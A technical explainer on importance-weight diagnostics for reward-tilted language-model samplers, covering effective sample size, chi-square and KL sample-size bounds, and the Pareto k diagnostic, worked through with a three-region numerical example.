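# Effective sample size and importance-weight diagnostics for reward-tilted text samplers

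## The target, the samplers and their weights

A reward-tilted text sampler draws texts from a language model's distribution after a reward has reshaped it. The reward is a number attached to each finished text, such as a preference model's score or a checker's verdict on a proof. The reshaping makes high-reward texts more probable than they are under the language model alone, and low-reward texts less probable. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) describe several familiar tasks as sampling of this kind, including fine-tuning on human feedback, automated red-teaming (the search for a model's harmful outputs) and infilling. The reshaped distribution can't be sampled directly, so a sampler draws from an easier one and attaches a correction factor, the importance weight, to each text. Effective sample size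 (roughly, how many equally weighted draws the weighted ones are worth) and weight variance both summarize how unequal the weights are.

### The target

Write p0(x) for the probability that the language model, here the *base model*, gives to a whole text x, and r(x) for the reward. The *reward-tilted target* is

σ(x) = p0(x)·exp(β·r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x)·exp(β·r(x)) over all texts x.

Each prompt has its own *partition function* Z, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The *tilt strength* β sets how much the reward counts. At β = 0 the target is the base model, and as β grows the target concentrates on the texts with the highest reward. Zhao and colleagues write exp(βr), but much of the literature writes exp(r/β), where a small β means a strong tilt.

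The formula is also the solution of a standard training problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from reinforcement learning on reward alone, whose optimum puts all probability on the single best text. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(a‖b) is the average of log(a/b) over draws from a, and it is zero only when a and b agree. For any distribution q over texts,

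β·(average reward under q) − KL(q‖p0) = log Z − KL(q‖σ).

Z does not depend on q, so the q that maximizes the left side is σ. In Bayesian terms, p0 is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence and σ is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target and approximating it are separate steps, and that either can go wrong without the other. Importance weights measure only the approximation, so exact samples from σ have equal weights even if σ is a poor choice of target.

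The distribution that actually produces the texts is the *proposal* q. It may be the base model, a fine-tuned model, or a model that some guidance signal steers while it writes. The *importance weight* of a text is

w(x) = p0(x)·exp(β·r(x)) / q(x).

When the base model is the proposal, p0 cancels and the weight is just exp(β·r(x)).

### An example with three regions

A *region* is a set of texts that the user names in advance, such as all answers that use one strategy. Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem whose possible answers fall into three regions. Most answers use a routine approach that receives no reward (A), some use a better approach (B), and a very few use an unusual argument that the reward model rates far above the rest (C). The base model is the proposal, and all texts within a region have the same weight.

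| Region | Base probability | Weight | Probability × weight | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 25% |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 8% |
| C | 0.00001 | 240,000 | 2.4 | 67% |
| All | 1 | | Z = 3.6 | 100% |

(A's exact probability is 0.89999, but the difference never matters.) Region C makes up one hundred-thousandth of the base model's output and two thirds of the target. Because the reward enters through an exponential, these extreme weights correspond at β = 1 to rewards of only 0, 1.1 and 12.4. Halving β reduces C's weight from 240,000 to about 490 and its target share to about half a percent, so a modest change in tilt strength can determine whether a rare region matters.

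Region C affects the two directions of the KL divergence very differently. The *reverse KL*, KL(q‖σ), is log Z minus the average of log w over draws from the sampler q. The *forward KL*, KL(σ‖q), is the average of log w over draws from the target σ, minus log Z. With the base model as q, the reverse KL is 1.17 nats (natural-log units) and the forward KL is 7.07. Region C accounts for almost none of the reverse KL and nearly all of the forward KL. A different proposal that never produces a C answer and splits its output 75 to 25 between A and B, as the target does within those two regions, has a reverse KL of 1.10. That is slightly better than the base model's, even though the proposal misses two thirds of the target. Its forward KL is infinite. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, which is why Zhao and colleagues want to use the forward KL to test for dropped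 modes. However, computing the forward KL requires draws from the target.

### Why the target resists token-by-token sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a single pass through the network gives the probabilities of the next token. To sample from σ one token at a time, one would multiply the base model's probability for each candidate token by the average of exp(β·r) over the base model's possible completions after that token, then rescale. For the empty text, that average is Z. Each later token requires a similar sum over all possible continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of length 100.

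Suppose that B and C answers begin with the same opening token and A answers begin with another. The B/C opening has probability 0.1 under the base model. Its completions have an average weight of 27, against 1 for the other opening, so its probability under the target is 0.75. But one completion in ten thousand contributes 24 of the 27. A sample of a handful of completions would probably miss it, giving an estimated average weight near 3 and an estimated target probability near 0.25.

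*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for a reward that arrives token by token. Reweighting each token by its own reward omits a "future correction" that is as hard to compute as Z and vanishes only at the last token. The paper's method replaces this correction with a search that scores blocks of tokens, keeps the best-scoring partial texts and returns a single text. The search raises accuracy on several benchmarks, but it produces no weights and is not designed to reproduce the target's proportions.

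Reweighting token by token can give very different results from reweighting whole texts, even for short strings. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small language model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions probable under both. Multiplying the two distributions is a reward tilt in which the distribution under one prompt is the base model and the log probability under the other is the reward. They scored 200 completions both by multiplying and rescaling at each token and by multiplying the probabilities of whole strings. The token-level version gave "a great guy." too much weight and "Carl Sagan." too little. They also scored the same completions under a prompt asking for someone who is both a physicist and an author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-string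 scores and at 0.090 with the token-level scores. This is a toy experiment with one pair of prompts, but the cause is general, because generic openings can score well at every token without leading to a completion that scores well as a whole.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws samples from a distribution other than σ and reweights them to correct for the difference. In *Advances in Importance Sampling*, Elvira and Martino (2021) trace it to 1950, when physicists used it to estimate the small probability that a nuclear particle gets through a shield.

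1. Draw N complete texts independently from the proposal q.
2. Weight each one. In practice one computes log w = log p0(x) + β·r(x) − log q(x), because the probability of a long text is too small to store as an ordinary number.
3. Normalize: divide each weight by the sum of all N.
4. Estimate or resample. The target average of any quantity is the sum of its values times the normalized weights, and the mean of the raw weights is Ẑ, the estimate of Z. Anyone who needs plain texts picks from the N with replacement, with the normalized weights as probabilities.

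In the example, a draw from B counts as much as three draws from A, and a draw from C as much as 240,000.

Ẑ is unbiased, meaning its expected value over repeated runs is Z for any N. A single run can still be far from Z, and often is when a small fraction of texts supplies most of Z. Estimated averages of other quantities are biased because the same random weights appear in the numerator and denominator, but this bias shrinks as N grows. If q equaled σ, every weight would equal Z, and so would Ẑ. The further q is from σ, the more draws the method needs. Elvira and Martino cite a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the forward KL. This holds as a rule of thumb when the log weights of target texts cluster around their average, which they don't in the three-region example.

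All of this requires q to give positive probability to every text that has positive probability under σ. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, use the term "false zero" for a text that the target contains but the proposal cannot generate. Drawing more samples does not fix this problem. The full base model, used as a proposal, always meets the condition. A proposal that cuts off unlikely tokens, as top-p and top-k decoding do, usually violates it unless the user builds the same cut-off into p0.

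### Particle sampling

Importance sampling completes every text, even one that is hopeless from its first line. A *particle sampler*, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, intervenes before the texts are finished. It carries K partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps.

1. Extend every particle by a token, or a block of tokens, from the proposal.
2. Weight every particle. The factor for this step is the base model's probability of the new piece divided by the proposal's, times the ratio of the new prefix's score to the old one's. The score is a guess at how the finished text will fare; the literature calls it a twist or shaping function.
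3. Resample: draw K particles with replacement in proportion to their weights, so that promising prefixes multiply and poor ones disappear, and give all the survivors the same weight. Many samplers do this only when effective sample size falls below a threshold.

When a text ends, its real reward replaces the guess. Without resampling, the guesses cancel out and the procedure is ordinary importance sampling. With resampling at every step, the estimate Ẑ is the product over steps of the mean weight. Poor guesses increase its variance, but Zhao and colleagues note that it stays unbiased however poor they are.

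B and C share an opening. A sampler that scored prefixes perfectly would raise the fraction of particles with that opening from a tenth to three quarters after one token, and would then favour C at the later token where B and C diverge. If the reward arrives only at the end and prefixes get no score, no such shift happens before the last token. Resampling also has a drawback, as Xefteri and colleagues point out, because the final texts share ancestors and are no longer independent.

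*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-guided decoding with two kinds of prefix score. A prefix-only score uses the rewards so far and takes little compute, but in general it steers the particles toward a distribution other than the target's true distribution over prefixes. A lookahead score adds an estimate from sampled continuations and matches that true distribution if the estimate is exact. The paper's algorithm weights particles with prefix-only scores under one target, then corrects low-reward duplicates using lookahead scores under a slightly different target. This design doesn't guarantee that the finished texts follow either target, and the weights measure distance only from the first.

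### What a sampler must deliver

Users want up to three things from a run: correct averages under the target, such as the expected toxicity of a reply; correct shares for each region, such as how much of a model's harmful output comes from each kind of failure; and an estimate of Z. Computing either KL divergence requires Z, and when the reward factor is the probability of meeting some requirement, Z is the chance that the base model meets it unaided. A region's share is itself an average (of a quantity that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside), but a run that gets one average right can still get the shares wrong. In the example, the base model puts 10% of its output in B and the target puts 8% there, so the unweighted draws are nearly right for B but badly off for A and C.

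The estimate of Z can be accurate even when a sampler draws from the regions in the wrong proportions. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that the expected mean weight equals Z whenever the proposal reaches every region, whatever the proportions. In the example, the base model's expected mean weight is 3.6, which equals Z, although 90% of its draws fall in A. Xu built samplers that were exact within each region but wrong about the proportions between regions. Even with up to 64% of the target's probability in the wrong place, the estimate of Z stayed within 4% of the true value. These were continuous mathematical targets, but the identity also holds for sums over texts. With enough draws, the wrong proportions are harmless to anyone who uses the weights, because the weights correct them, but they matter to anyone who ships a fine-tuned model and uses its raw output.

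Xu distinguishes between a sampler that never enters some regions and one that enters every region but in the wrong proportions. Two training runs of one sampler design on the same target, differing in a single training setting, showed one failure each. One run reached 1 of 32 regions and the other reached all 32, and both under-represented about 56% of the target. Here, a *missed region* is a region with substantial target probability from which the run has no draws. A region can be missed because the proposal cannot generate such texts or because it rarely does.

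The shares can also be right while Z is wrong or absent. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies Z by a factor but doesn't change the target, so an unnoticed offset in a reward model makes only Ẑ wrong. Resampled texts passed on without their weights keep the shares but lose Ẑ. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, prove that approximate sampling and estimating Z need different numbers of draws under the same limits on how far proposal and target diverge. How accurate Ẑ must be also depends on its use. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), on training reasoning models, estimates Z for each problem and reports no clear advantage from using 128 samples rather than 4. That finding concerns the trained models' results and doesn't show that 4 samples are enough to estimate Z itself.

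### What the draws can tell a diagnostic

A diagnostic computed from the sampler's own draws uses only the weights of the texts that the run produced, plus any region labels the user adds to show where those texts fell. It can use Ẑ, which is computed from the same weights, but not Z. A user can compute the weight of a text that the sampler did not write, since the formula needs only p0, r and q, but somebody has to find that text first. In the example, any such diagnostic is computed from a list of ones and threes, which do not depend on region C, and one entry of 240,000 for each draw from region C.

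## Computing effective sample size and weight variance

A run on one prompt yields N texts and N log weights. The *effective sample size* (ESS) reduces them to one number,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight dwarfs the others. If the reward only admits or rejects texts and the base model is the proposal, every weight is 1 or 0 and ESS is just the number of admitted texts.

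### The calculation

Log weights can run into the hundreds in either direction, so exponentiating them directly may overflow or round to zero. The safe order is:

1. Find the largest log weight and subtract it from all of them. This divides every weight by the same constant, which cancels in the ESS.
2. Exponentiate the differences. The largest is now 1. Call their sum S₁ and the sum of their squares S₂.
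3. ESS is S₁²/S₂. Divide it by N to get the ESS fraction.
4. The largest weight's share of the total is 1/S₁.
5. log Ẑ is the log weight subtracted in step 1, plus log(S₁/N).

Rejected texts, with weight zero, still count in N. Dropping them first inflates both the ESS fraction and Ẑ.

ESS and weight variance have to be computed separately for each prompt, because each prompt has its own Z. Suppose two prompts each produce 100 equal weights, but the reward model scores every answer to one of them 4.6 points higher. At β = 1, that prompt's weights are about 100 times as large. Each prompt alone has an ESS of 100 out of 100, but the pooled list has an ESS of about 102 out of 200, even though neither run has a problem. Averaging the per-prompt ESS fractions hides the worst prompts, so the lowest fractions are worth reporting separately.

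A typical run of 1,000 draws in the three-region example has about 900 answers from A, 100 from B and none from C. The weights sum to 1,200 and their squares to 1,800, so ESS is 800, or 80% of the draws. The largest weight is 0.25% of the total, and Ẑ is 1.2, while the true Z is 3.6. About one run in a hundred contains a C answer, which has 99.5% of that run's total weight, lowers its ESS to 1.01 and raises its Ẑ to about 241.

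If the largest share of the total weight is Q, the ESS lies between 1/Q and 1/Q². An ESS of 100 is therefore compatible with one text having a tenth of all the weight, so it is worth reporting both numbers.

### What the ratio of draws to ESS estimates

Dividing N by ESS gives the mean squared weight over the squared mean weight. As N grows, this approaches E_q[w²]/Z², where E_q is an average over draws from the proposal. Since w/Z = σ(x)/q(x),

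N/ESS → E_q[(σ/q)²] = 1 + χ²(σ‖q).

The *chi-square divergence* of the target from the proposal, χ²(σ‖q), is the average over q of (σ/q − 1)². It is zero when the two distributions agree. In *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) use the link between χ² and ESS to derive a sample-size requirement. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the weighted average is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. This bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 when N is at least 400(1 + χ²), though many quantities need far fewer draws.

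For any list of N weights, the relative variance (the variance divided by the squared mean) is exactly N/ESS − 1. A user needs only one of ESS and relative variance, since each can be computed from the other. The raw variance is a poor diagnostic to report because adding a constant to the reward changes it.

In the three-region example, the true value of 1 + χ² is about 44,400, so the true ESS fraction is 0.002%. The typical run above estimates 1 + χ² as N/ESS = 1.25. No run of that length could have come close to the true value, because ESS is at least 1 and N/ESS is therefore at most N. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives a necessary condition on sample size from bounds of this kind. The chi-square divergence of N normalized weights from equal weights is at most N − 1, and their KL divergence is at most log N. When the true divergence is well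 above its bound, N draws are too few.

ESS is also harder to estimate than Z. With the base model as proposal, w² = exp(2β·r(x)), so the mean squared weight is the partition function at twice the tilt strength:

1 + χ² = Z(2β) / Z(β)².

A run long enough to estimate Z at the chosen tilt may be much too short to estimate it at double the tilt. When that happens, the computed ESS is usually too high.

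### Kong's approximation

The formula is an approximation to something more specific. Suppose the user wants the target average I of some quantity h(x), such as toxicity, or the share of a region (h is 1 inside the region and 0 outside). The exact effective sample size compares two estimates of I:

exact ESS = N × (variance of the average over N exact target samples) / (variance of the weighted average over N proposal draws).

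Neither variance is computable in practice. Augustine Kong proposed an approximation in a 1992 technical report, and Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, fill in the steps that the report left out. With W = w/Z, the argument condenses to this:

1. The weighted average is a ratio of two random sums. Replacing the ratio by its linear approximation (the delta method) gives a variance of E_q[W²(h − I)²]/N.
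2. Because W = σ/q, one factor of W converts an average over q into an average over σ, so the variance is E_σ[W(h − I)²]/N.
3. Replace the average of the product by the product of the averages, E_σ[W]·E_σ[(h − I)²].
4. The factor E_σ[(h − I)²], divided by N, is the variance with N exact target samples, so it cancels. What remains is N/E_σ[W], which equals N/(1 + χ²).
5. Estimate Z and E_q[w²] by sample means. The result is (Σw)²/Σw².

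Step 3 removes h, the quantity being averaged. This step is exact only if W and (h − I)² are uncorrelated under the target, and they usually aren't. Kong and two co-authors later acknowledged that the discarded term is not guaranteed to be small, and considered it convenient that the result doesn't depend on h. Elvira and colleagues take the absence of h as proof that the approximation is loose, because how well a proposal works depends on the quantity being averaged.

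The three-region example shows how loose the formula can be. By the formula, one exact target sample is worth about 44,400 draws from the base model, whatever the user is estimating. By the large-sample variance in step 2, the figure is about 22,200 for the share of region C, about 4,000 for the share of region B, and 0.69 for the average of a quantity that is 1 on A, −3 on B and 0 on C. A long enough run from the base model would estimate that average more accurately than the same number of exact target samples, because the base model produces more A and B answers than the target does. The exact ESS is then greater than N, but the formula's ESS can never exceed N.

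Elvira and colleagues doubt several other steps:

- The derivation uses the variance of the weighted average and leaves out its bias, which can be large when N is small.
- It treats the target as already normalized (Z = 1) and relaxes this at the end.
- It assumes independent draws from a single proposal, although ESS is most common in particle samplers and adaptive schemes, where neither holds.

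The formula also uses only the weights, so after resampling, when all the weights are equal, it gives an ESS of N even if the sample is N copies of one text. Its value is never below 1, so it cannot be used to detect a weighted average with infinite variance, for which the exact ESS is zero.

Their experiments with one-dimensional normal distributions show errors in both directions. When the proposal had the right width but the wrong centre, the formula overestimated ESS at every sample size tested (4, 16 and 256), and the error grew as the centres moved further apart. When the centre was right but the proposal was too wide, the formula sometimes underestimated ESS, and for moderate widths the exact ESS was above N. A low ESS therefore does not always mean the method is failing. In a third test, the proposal equalled the target, so ESS was always N, but the relative error in estimating the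 probability of an extreme value grew without limit as the value became more extreme.

One of their remedies replaces each weight w in the formula with |h(x)|·w. When h is the indicator function of a region, this gives the ESS of the draws inside that region. In the typical run above, it is 900 for A and 100 for B. For C it is 0/0, which a user should report as "no draws".

Off-policy evaluation uses data generated by one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Dutta, Liu and Tang, ICML 2026) objects to reporting ESS as evidence that such an estimate is reliable. The same normalized weights can go with different errors when the variance of the outcome changes, and some off-policy estimators aren't weighted averages. The paper proposes reporting the width of a confidence interval and checking in simulations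 how often such intervals contain the true value.

An interval has the advantage of depending on h, but it is still computed from the same draws. In the typical three-region run, the estimated share of region B is 25%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, while the true share is 8%. Simulation can expose this failure only if the simulated problem contains something like region C.

### Normally distributed rewards

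One case has an exact answer that is easy to remember. Suppose the base model is the proposal and the rewards of its texts follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The weights exp(βr) are then lognormal, with

E[w] = exp(βm + β²s²/2) and E[w²] = exp(2βm + 2β²s²).

Dividing E[w²] by the square of E[w] gives 1 + χ² = exp(β²s²), so the ESS fraction is exp(−β²s²). Sanz-Alonso and Wang's closed form for two normal distributions gives the same result. The fraction is about 37% at βs = 1, 1.8% at βs = 2, and 0.012% at βs = 3, or about one effective draw per 8,100 samples.

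Under the target, the rewards are again normal with standard deviation s, but their mean is higher by β·s², or βs standard deviations. At βs = 3, only about one base-model text in 740 reaches the target's mean reward. The product βs is the useful quantity because it stays the same when the reward is rescaled and β is adjusted to keep the same target.

A few hundred base-model texts are enough to estimate s, so the formula exp(−β²s²) can also be used to forecast the ESS fraction at any tilt strength before the full run. The forecast assumes that rewards stay normally distributed far into the upper tail, where a pilot run has few or no texts. In the three-region example at β = 1, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.33, which gives a forecast of 90%, but the true ESS fraction is 0.002%. A high forecast is therefore weak evidence that the true fraction is high, though a low forecast is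 still a good reason to choose a better proposal.

### How many draws are enough

The chi-square divergence gives a sufficient number of draws. In some settings a much smaller number will do, about exp(L), where L is the forward KL. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove this rule in their Theorem 1.1, which has two halves. With n = exp(L + t) draws, for t ≥ 0, the expected relative error of Ẑ is at most

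e^(−t/4) + 2·√P_σ(log W > L + t/2),

where P_σ is a probability under the target. With n = exp(L − t) draws, the probability that Ẑ reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of Z is at most

e^(−t/2) + P_σ(log W ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The theorem also bounds the error of other averages when Z is known, and a companion theorem covers normalized weights.

Both bounds are useful only if log W is close to its average L for most target texts. This concentration condition often holds when the log weight is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions. It fails in the three-region example, where log W is 11.1 on region C and negative on A and B, so it is never near its average of 7.07. There, exp(L) is about 1,200 draws, but a run of that size has about a 1% chance of containing a C answer. The upper bound does not become informative until n is about 3.8 million.

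In the normal case, log W under the target is also normal, with mean L = β²s²/2 and standard deviation βs. The KL requirement is therefore exp(β²s²/2), the square root of the chi-square requirement exp(β²s²). But exp(L) draws are too few, because at n = exp(L) half the target's probability lies on texts with W greater than n, and a single draw of any such text would add more than Z to Ẑ. The last column of the table adds two standard deviations to L, which reduces that share to 2.3%.

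| βs | ESS fraction | exp(forward KL) | 1 + χ² | exp(forward KL + 2 s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 7.4 | 55 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 90 | 8,100 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000000014% | 270,000 | 72 billion | 5.9 billion |

With this margin, the KL rule requires fewer draws than 1 + χ² only when βs is above 4, where both numbers are already in the millions. At ordinary tilt strengths, the two rules differ less than their exponents suggest. The theorem is useful mainly for its negative half, which shows that sampling with far fewer than exp(L) draws will fail when the log weights are concentrated.

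The gap between the rules matters more when interpreting a low ESS. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that draws on the order of 1 + χ² are also necessary, assuming W stays close to its average under the target. Lognormal weights violate this assumption once βs passes about 0.8. A run can therefore have a poor true ESS and still usually give a good Ẑ, because the variance comes from rare runs with very large errors. For weights with infinite variance, Sanz-Alonso suggests instead using N divided by the exponential of the KL divergence of the normalized weights from equal weights. In the typical three-region run this is 912, against an ordinary ESS of 800, but it gives no more information about region C.

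### The largest share as a diagnostic

A practitioner can't evaluate exp(L) without knowing the target, so Chatterjee and Diaconis propose watching Q_n, the largest weight's share of the total after n draws. Under their concentration condition, with fewer than exp(L) draws, a few of the largest weights make up most of the total, so Q_n stays well away from zero. Their criterion compares the expected value of Q_n, estimated by averaging over repeated runs, with a threshold such as 0.01. The reciprocal of Q_n, the total weight divided by the largest weight, is the ∞-ESS that Huggins and Roy proposed for particle samplers. It is never larger than the ordinary ESS.

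In a test on random self-avoiding paths across a 10-by-10 grid, with 31 repeats at each sample size, the average largest share of the total weight held by a single draw was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and tiny at 100,000. A small expected share is provably necessary for an accurate estimate, but it has been proved sufficient only for a class of physical models in which the tilt meets no abrupt transition on the way from proposal to target. In one counterexample, the proposal is uniform on the numbers 1 to N, and the target puts half its probability on N and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. After many draws that all miss N, the weights are equal and the largest share is small, even though the sample has missed half of the target's probability.

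Region C has the same structure. The exact expected share at 1,000 draws is about 1.2%, slightly over the threshold, because one run in a hundred has a share near 1. Ten repeats will most likely include no such run, in which case their average will be 0.25%. Repeating the run also multiplies the compute needed. A user with enough compute for ten runs should also pool the draws for the final estimate.

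### Estimating the share of a rare region

Theorem 1.1 concerns absolute error, which is uninformative for a region with a small target share, since even an estimate of zero would have a small absolute error. For relative error, Theorem 1.3 of Chatterjee and Diaconis puts the number of draws needed at about exp(KL(σ_R‖q)), where σ_R is the target restricted to region R and rescaled. This again requires the log weights to concentrate, here within R.

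This number splits into two factors. With q(R) for the probability that the proposal lands in R, and q_R for the proposal restricted to R,

exp(KL(σ_R‖q)) = (1/q(R)) × exp(KL(σ_R‖q_R)).

The run needs enough draws to reach the region and then to cover the variation within it. In the example, the weights within each region are equal, so the requirement reduces to 1/q(R), which is 10 draws for B and 100,000 for C. In practice, the run needs a sizeable multiple of these numbers.

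The theorem assumes that Z is known. When Z is estimated, an accurate share for one region also requires an accurate total over all regions. In the typical run of 1,000 draws, the weights of the B answers add up to 300, or 0.3 per draw, which is exactly Z times B's share. But Ẑ is 1.2 in this run while Z is 3.6, so dividing 0.3 by Ẑ makes B's estimated share three times too large.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the theorem. It considers a sequence of increasingly hard problems and shows that the ratio of estimate to truth tends to 1 if and only if σ_R(x)/(n q(x)) tends to zero in probability for texts x drawn from σ_R. A single draw of x adds exactly this amount to the ratio, so the condition means that a typical target text would barely change the estimate if the run produced it.

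The condition resolves the case of sample sizes near exp(KL), which the earlier theorem left open. When the standard deviation of the log weight grows without bound, as with normal rewards, the log of the sample size must exceed the KL by a margin that grows faster than that standard deviation. Beh and colleagues also show that the expected number of hits in the region must grow without bound, but that this is not sufficient.

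In their main worked case, the KL and chi-square criteria give very different results. They estimate the probability that a normal variable exceeds a high threshold, using as the proposal the normal distribution closest in KL to the conditional distribution. As the threshold rises, the KL tends to only 0.42, so any growing number of draws gives a consistent estimate, whereas plain sampling needs many more than one over the probability. But the fitted proposal is narrow, and beyond the threshold its tail falls much faster than the target's, so the weights grow without bound and their variance is infinite. The true ESS fraction is therefore zero even though the estimate converges. They conjecture that where plain sampling also converges, it may do so faster. A proposal fitted too tightly to the high-reward texts would carry the same risk, so the shape of the weights' tail, which the Pareto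 k diagnostic estimates, matters in addition to their variance.

### How far a sample can be tilted

In *Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Tilted Distributions* (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Iyer, Mandal and colleagues work out how large β can become, for a fixed set of base-model draws, before the reweighted sample stops resembling the target. Their results cover one-dimensional and vector quantities, and they measure error by the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distributions. The quantity 1 + χ², which they write as one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, controls this error.

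If 1 + χ² grows more slowly than the number of draws n, the gap tends to zero. The other two results are for a bounded quantity whose distribution thins out regularly towards its maximum. If 1 + χ² grows in proportion to n, the reweighted sample converges to a random limit that differs from the target. If it grows faster than n, the reweighted sample concentrates on its highest draw.

How fast 1 + χ² grows with β depends on the top of the reward distribution. For a reward uniform on [0, 1], 1 + χ² is about β/2, so the ESS fraction is still 2% at β = 100. For a normal reward with the same standard deviation s, βs would be about 29 and the ESS fraction would be near 10^(−362). In general, the number of draws needed grows as a power of β for bounded rewards like the uniform one, and faster than any power for unbounded rewards.

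Clipping or squashing a reward bounds it but changes the target, and the required sample size can still be large. In the three-region example, the reward never exceeds 12.4, yet 1 + χ² rises from 3.1 at β = 0.5 to about 44,000 at β = 1. As β increases further, the target concentrates entirely on region C and 1 + χ² levels off at 100,000, the reciprocal of C's probability under the base model.

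## Fitting the tail of the weights: the Pareto k diagnostic

The number of draws that a tilt needs depends on the largest weights, and ESS is a poor guide to those because it averages squared weights over a run that may not contain them. *Pareto k* is the shape parameter of a curve fitted to the largest weights in a run, and it indicates how much larger the weights just beyond them are likely to be. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) combines this diagnostic with a method for stabilizing the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis objected that variance-based diagnostics are themselves importance sampling estimates, so they fail along with the estimate they are meant to check. Pareto k avoids this objection because it comes from a fitted curve.

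### What k says about moments

For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which draws exceed a high threshold u follow approximately a *generalized Pareto distribution*. Under this distribution, the probability of exceeding u by more than y is

(1 + k·y/τ)^(−1/k),

where τ sets the scale and k the shape. At k = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/τ). When k is negative, the distribution has a largest possible value. When k is positive, the tail falls like y^(−1/k), so the average of w^m is finite only for powers m below 1/k. That gives three cases:

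- Below k = 0.5, the weights have a finite variance, and the error of a weighted average eventually shrinks like 1/√N.
- From 0.5 up to 1, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the true ESS fraction is zero. The error still shrinks, but more slowly.
- At 1 and above, the mean does not exist.

*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao et al., 2018) uses k to measure how far a proposal is from its target. The Rényi divergences are a family indexed by order, with the forward KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. The divergence of the target from the proposal is finite at orders below 1/k and infinite above. The true k cannot exceed 1, because the mean weight is Z, which is finite. The fitted value, k̂, can exceed 1 in a finite run, which indicates very poor performance at that sample size. Adding a constant to the reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves k̂ unchanged.

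### The algorithm

Pareto smoothed importance sampling takes the N weights of one prompt and proceeds as follows.

1. Rescale and exponentiate the log weights as for ESS, then sort the results.
2. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2N and 3√N, rounded down. This gives 20 weights out of 100, 94 out of 1,000 and 300 out of 10,000.
3. Set the threshold u to the largest weight outside this group.
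4. Fit τ and k to the M excesses over u. The fitting method, due to Zhang and Stephens, averages over a grid of candidate values in proportion to how well each explains the data. Then pull the fitted k toward 0.5 by computing k̂ = (M·k + 5)/(M + 10), which has the effect of adding ten tail draws that point to 0.5.
5. Replace the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. The z-th smallest of them becomes u + (τ/k̂)·[(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k̂) − 1]. Any replacement above the largest raw weight is cut back to that weight.
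6. Compute averages, their standard errors and ESS from the new weights, and warn the user if k̂ exceeds min(1 − 1/log₁₀N, 0.7).

The standard error in step 6 is the square root of Σ v²(h − ĥ)², where v is a text's normalized weight, h is the value of the quantity for that text, and ĥ is the weighted average of h.

Smoothing adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance. Vehtari and colleagues prove that an idealized version with fixed τ and k converges to the right answer, and that its variance goes to zero even when the raw weights have infinite variance. But the mean of the smoothed weights is a biased estimate of Z, so anyone who relies on unbiasedness needs the raw weights too. The cut-off in step 6 applies to the smoothed estimate. When k is above 0.5, the raw weights need more draws to reach the same accuracy.

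### The cut-offs and the simulations behind them

The largest of N draws from a tail with shape k grows like N^k. Its contribution to an average over N draws is therefore of order N^(k−1), and for k above about 0.5 the error of the smoothed estimate shrinks at this rate. Holding the error near 10% requires about

N = 10^(1/(1−k))

draws. Solving for k gives the cut-off 1 − 1/log₁₀N, which is 0.5 at 100 draws, 0.67 at 1,000, 0.75 at 10,000 and 0.8 at 100,000.

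The cut-off reaches 0.7 at about 2,000 draws, and Vehtari and colleagues cap it there because above 0.7 the bias from smoothing outweighs the random error at any sample size. The standard error measures only the random part, so it becomes too small to reflect the total error. A run of 100,000 draws with k̂ = 0.78 may well give an accurate estimate, but its standard error is not good evidence of that. The error also falls slowly with more draws in this range. At k = 0.7, halving it takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times when the variance is comfortably finite.

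These cut-offs replaced an older pair. Yao and colleagues called a proposal good below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7, whatever the number of draws. According to R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic*, which covers a widely used package, the 2024 paper introduced the sample-size-dependent rule. A report that calls k̂ = 0.6 acceptable on 200 draws is using the old rule, because the new cut-off at that sample size is 0.57.

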